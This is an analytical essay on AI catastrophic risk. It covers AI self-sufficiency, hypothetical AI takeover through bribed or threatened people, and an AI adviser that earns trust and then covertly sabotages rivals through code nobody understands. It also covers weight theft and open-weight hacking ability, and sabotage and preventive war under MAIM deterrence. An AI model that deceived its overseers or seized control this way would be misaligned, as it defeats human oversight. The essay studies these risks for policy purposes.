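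Cotra thinks the main problem is the robots' brains, while Lee thinks their bodies are also far from good enough. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up an object without crushing it. Brooks, a veteran robotics researcher, argues that humanoids will make economic sense only if they can handle objects as well as people do. The debate's moderator adds that robots may lack the sensors to collect the data they would need to learn this skill.

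Remote-controlled robots provide some evidence for Cotra's side. Byrnes notes that students have built one for about $20,000 that can vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal when a person operates it. If a person can cook with the robot's hands, the hands are good enough for cooking, and the robot needs a better controller to do it alone. But a cooked meal is little evidence that the robot could repair a pump every day for ten years. Lee thinks reliability and the cost of repairs are a huge obstacle, and Byrnes's two robots show why they matter so much.

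Scaling up could also be slow. In about 2020, Lee visited a company whose delivery robots already seemed to work well on a university campus. Six years later the company was much bigger, but its robots were still not everywhere. Lee says Waymo's self-driving cars handled 99 percent of situations correctly about ten years ago, but the company still needs years to replace most taxis.

If humanoid production started at 10,000 a year and doubled every year, factories would make about 10 million robots ten years later and would have built about 20 million in total. If each robot could do at least one person's job, that would be roughly enough to replace tens of millions of workers. But if the average robot lasted only a year, about 10 million would be in use. Nobody knows whether production will keep doubling, and the calculation assumes that the robots could do the work.

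In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposes a milestone that accounts for all of this. An AI population is self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human had died. Cotra thinks AI might reach this milestone within five years and is more likely than not to reach it within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years. They disagree partly because Cotra is more willing to believe that a superintelligence could invent something better than robots, such as microscopic machines that copy themselves.

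An AI that wants to kill everyone and survive must be self-sufficient. Planned Obsolescence notes that AI might take over and keep control while still depending on people for important physical work. In the debate, Cotra therefore also wants to track how many people AI needs. While it needs tens of millions, an AI has to keep much of the world economy running and most of those people willing to work. If the number fell to a few thousand, the AI might manage with a small group of people it had bribed, threatened or convinced.

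## Whether a model that takes no actions can be dangerous

Bribing, threatening and hiring people are actions, so a model that only answers questions can't do them, and stored weights can't even answer questions.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has about 3 trillion weights. At one byte per weight, they take up 3 terabytes, which fits on a storage drive that anyone can buy. Taken literally, the mere existence of the weights is harmless, because they don't hurt anybody while no computer is running the model.

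People can become able to do more with the same file as chips get cheaper and programmers write better software for running models. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that further training and better agent software can extend a model's abilities in ways its developers do not entirely foresee. A leaked file may also become less dangerous once people have repaired the flaws it could have helped an attacker find.

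A model that takes no actions can lead to harm only if somebody acts. A person might act on the model's answers, or get hold of its weights and build an agent from them. A foreign government might also attack because of what it believes the model can do.

### People who act on the answers

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument for existential risk from AI is about systems that combine advanced abilities with planning and an understanding of how power works. But a person can supply the planning and understanding if the model lacks them.

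Suppose an intelligence agency has a system that only answers questions but is better than any expert at finding software flaws and writing persuasive messages. Officers ask it how to get into a rival's network, carry out the answer, describe what happened and ask again. They choose the targets and decide when to hide and when to strike, relying on the system for expertise. If they used it to seize power permanently, almost everyone would lose control of their future to a few people.

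People have supplied the strategy for a sophisticated weapon before. The program Stuxnet damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant with no understanding of nuclear politics. Its makers spent years on planning and intelligence work. A very capable model would be useful for many more kinds of attack than Stuxnet was.

Still, having to act through a person limits what a model can do. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents exchanged 2.7 million messages in 88 hours. One person reading and passing on a message a minute, for 2,000 hours a year, would need more than 22 years to relay them all. People also back out, talk to friends and leave payment records, so the police can use ordinary methods against them.

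Limiting a model to answering questions would do a lot to protect people against an attack on thousands of companies at once, because such an attack needs a huge number of quick decisions. It would do rather little against somebody trying to make a biological weapon, who might need only a few hundred good answers because most of the time would go into laboratory work.

The user doesn't have to be malicious, either. Sotala's AI adviser, which nobody dares refuse, belongs to a company that only wants to do well. In one of Sotala's scenarios, Google follows a strategy AI's advice on which products to launch. The advice makes Google more powerful and then leads it to act in increasingly questionable ways, but by that time Google is too strong for society to stop.

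A calculation shows why managers might stop arguing with such an adviser. Suppose a manager is right about 80 percent of yes-or-no decisions, the adviser is right about 99 percent, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on about 21 of every 100 decisions, and the manager will be wrong in about 96 percent of those disagreements. Deferring is sensible in each case, but a manager who always defers is no longer a check on the adviser. If the adviser had a harmful aim, it could give excellent advice for years and then rely on its reputation to get one harmful recommendation accepted.

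In Sotala's scenario, the adviser also writes code that is hard to understand and that secretly sabotages other people's AI projects until Google dominates the world. Such a system only appears to take no actions, because when people run its programs without understanding them, it acts through those programs. A company that wanted its adviser only to advise would have to check the code as carefully as a stranger's. This takes time, and its competitors may not do it.

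"Mere existence" describes the intelligence agency's case badly, since the officers chose to attack people and used the best tool they had. It fits the company slightly better because nobody there meant harm, but the managers still had to install the adviser and keep obeying it. Other firms might gradually hand over their decisions in a similar way, without any single adviser in charge.

### From a file to an agent

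The officers could also stop passing messages by hand and run the model in a loop with tools, which would turn the answer-only system into an agent. If a company runs the model on its own computers, a customer can do this, but the company can watch for misuse and close the account. Somebody with a copy of the weights can do it without anyone's permission.

One way to get a copy of a model is to steal its weights. At a gigabit a second, a 3-terabyte file takes less than seven hours to copy. If the developer limits outgoing traffic to a hundredth of that speed, copying takes four weeks, and the thief is much more likely to get caught. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, expect that sophisticated states might steal weights despite strict security, since employees make mistakes, take bribes and change their minds about the project. Even the Manhattan Project leaked key information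 to the Soviet Union. Disconnecting the computers from outside networks and keeping the staff under intense surveillance would help, but might drive away the best researchers.

The thief then needs somewhere to run the model. If an AI chip has about 200 gigabytes of memory, a 3-terabyte model and its working data need about 16 chips. At $5 an hour per chip, that costs $80 an hour. Running thousands of copies at high speed would cost far more, but a criminal gang could easily afford to run one copy.

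Developers publish the weights of models not far behind the best, so most people won't need to steal anything. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match earlier frontier scores. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Epoch AI found that open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months in overall ability since January.

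How far open models lag behind closed ones depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions, but 8 to 10 months on those with private questions. Developers may have tuned their models to the public questions, so the longer figure is probably a better guide to unfamiliar work. Barry estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, is as good at hacking as the best closed models were six or seven months earlier.

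A lag of six and a half months can still mean a large difference in ability. If hacking skill grew as fast as METR's time horizons, which doubled every four months, a model that far behind would manage tasks about a third as long. But defenders can also use the lag to estimate roughly how long they have to prepare. OpenAI concluded by early September 2026 that Astra had "critical" cyber ability. If Barry's gap holds, an open-weight model could reach the same level in March or April 2027, and no company could monitor its users or withdraw it.

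Weaker models are already useful to attackers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM-5.3 studied security fixes for Firefox that were public but had not yet reached users. It turned them into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 per attack. An attacker with this ability can exploit a flaw that someone else discovered, as long as they act before users receive the fix.

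*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the model's training before releasing the weights, to make it less useful for cyberattacks. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 percent to 81 percent, which doubled the number of tasks it failed. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had scored 33 percent, so the removal undid only about a sixth of the new model's improvement.

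Removing the material probably had a limited effect because breaking into software draws on the same skills as writing it. A company that wants to sell a model that excels at programming can't easily avoid making it fairly good at hacking too. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the new model differs from Kimi K3 mainly in having had much more training by trial and error, across hundreds of kinds of task. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) describes it as Moonshot's most capable model of its size.

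People who download the weights can also train the model further on hacking material. That should be harder than removing its refusals of dangerous requests, since it takes good training material, but a lot of that is public. British and American government institutes tested one such model, Kimi K3, on 41 flaws in part of the Chrome browser. It did much worse than the leading American models and couldn't complete the hardest stages of an attack, but The Decoder reports that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks, so people would hardly have needed to modify it to get that help.

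The last good opportunity to intervene is before a model's weights are published, since nobody can recall the copies afterwards. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) says its weights were due by 27 July. Governments that found something alarming would have had eleven days to persuade Moonshot to delay publishing them.

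Stealing a model, publishing it and building an agent from it are all human choices, but the risk depends heavily on how many people can make the last one. Suppose one person in a million would use a certain model to attempt mass murder in a given year if they could. If only 1,000 employees can use it without supervision, the chance that at least one of them would try that year is 0.1 percent. If a million people have the weights, the chance is 63 percent. The one-in-a-million rate is invented, and most attempts would fail, but the example shows why publishing a very dangerous model would be so much riskier than keeping it private.

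In such a case, "mere existence" is a fair shorthand. Somebody still has to choose to do harm, just as somebody has to choose to use missing nuclear material. But when enough people have the opportunity, it makes little sense to plan on none of them taking it. For a model locked inside one company, the phrase obscures who can access the model, which is the most important question.

### Governments that act on what they believe

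A model might also be dangerous because of how other countries react to it. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, proposes that states deter one another from racing to superintelligence. It argues that a state that is falling behind has a reason to sabotage its rival's project early, because the rival could use a superintelligence to dominate everyone else, or could lose control of it and put every country at risk. Each side knows that the other would sabotage its project, so neither should dare to try for sole control.

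Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that discouraged nuclear war. The sabotage could begin with covert interference in a training run, which would give the rival a chance to back down. If the rival carried on, the sabotage could escalate to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres and finally wider hostilities.

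Katzke and Futerman think the same fears could lead to war. They examine the claim that the United States must build superintelligence before China does, which assumes that the first state to have it will gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their own survival first. But if both assumptions are true, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence, because a superintelligence that could disable their nuclear weapons would remove their main protection against attack. They might prefer to bomb data centres and chip factories first, and hope that the war stayed limited.

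Security doesn't solve this problem. If spies can steal the weights, the United States gains no lasting lead, and if they can't, the rival may decide that force is its only remaining option. Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons the rival might not use force. It might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race. The United States might hide its progress, but a project that size would be visible in its energy use, supply chains and staff. Or the rival might expect to win, which would require a race so close that neither side had time for safety.

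Suppose a government regards subjugation as 20 times as bad as the expected cost of an attack, including the risk of retaliation. Let b be the probability it gives to the rival's project leading to subjugation, and s the chance that an attack would prevent this. Attacking looks worthwhile if

b × s × 20 > 1.

If the attack is certain to work, believing there is a 5 percent chance of subjugation is enough to justify it. If the attack works one time in four, that perceived chance has to exceed 20 percent. Real governments don't decide on war this way, but the formula shows that their decision depends on their beliefs about the model, and the model's actual capabilities matter only if they change those beliefs.

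A model much weaker than rival countries feared could therefore start a war. Patell and Guest (2026) make this point in *Demonstrating Restraint*, though they doubt that AI could give any country a decisive advantage. A state would need to reduce the harm from nuclear retaliation to a level it could accept, which is technically very demanding. Foreign governments might still fear that the United States would succeed.

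Patell and Guest use AlphaGo as an example of how such beliefs can form. The DeepMind program beat the best human Go players but could do nothing except play a board game. Chinese military researchers nevertheless treated DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. Mistaken beliefs about weapons have also contributed to war. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq partly because of weapons stockpiles that inspectors never found. A similar mistake between nuclear powers could kill far more than ten million people.

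This danger can arise before the model exists, so "mere existence" is the wrong description of its cause. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the pursuit of superintelligence alone might tempt rivals to act, so a half-finished data centre and a rumour could be enough. A finished model that no foreign government knew about would provoke nobody, because the danger always depends on a government deciding to attack.

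The likelihood of such a war is disputed. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, worked through three scenarios and judged the probability to be low in absolute terms. They thought a state that already had human-level AI was more likely to attack to preserve its monopoly than a state without it was to attack to prevent one. According to the newsletter Import AI, RAND's research on preventive attack finds the odds highest when leaders believe in powerful AI. If that is right, advisers who warn governments about what AI might do could make an attack more likely.

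In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND doubts that a moment for an attack would ever come. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no single advance would give one side complete dominance. American officials assume they are ahead, and Chinese experts mostly see a long competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. He also argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other without nuclear weapons. But he accepts that perceptions will matter at least as much as reality, and that a sudden breakthrough could change them.

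Other critics think MAIM would fail as a deterrent. MIRI objects that AI takes over research gradually, so nobody could say exactly when a project had gone too far, and a state could keep advancing without ever giving its rival a clear reason to act. Sabotage would also mostly delay projects. Even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In tabletop exercises, American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the projects but didn't stop them. MIRI would prefer limits on chip factories and large data centres, which are easier to see.

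AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) similarly argues that states would struggle to observe one another's progress. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, adds that a victim might not know who had sabotaged its project. In the nuclear standoff, by contrast, each side could count the other's missiles and knew it could strike back.

These objections weaken the case for MAIM, but most of them don't make war seem less likely. If governments can't tell how far a rival has got, they may attack too early or blame the wrong country for an accident. War would be less likely if progress is gradual, as Mazarr argues. But it might be more likely if nobody can see the threshold, and he warns of a balance in which each side watches the other with near-paranoia. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that capable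 states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that the aim is to turn this impulse into something more stable. That is a reasonable answer if the impulse is as strong as they think, which Mazarr disputes.

Since the danger comes from beliefs, governments could reduce it without changing the model. Katzke and Futerman think the United States and China would both prefer that nobody built superintelligence, if each could trust the other not to build it. In their example, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If it regards the two outcomes as equally bad, it goes ahead. If inspections reduced the chance of China building one to 5 percent, it would stop. The example assumes that inspections would work.

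Patell and Guest propose instead that the United States show it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, even if it could. Public promises would be a start, but a state that expected to dominate the world might not care much about its reputation, and a later president might not want to keep those promises. Patell and Guest still think modest reassurance could help, because a rival unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible needs less persuading. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) would rather make each country's AI industry and defences hard to knock out, whatever its rivals build. A government that expects to survive its rival's new model has much less reason to attack before finding out what the model can do.
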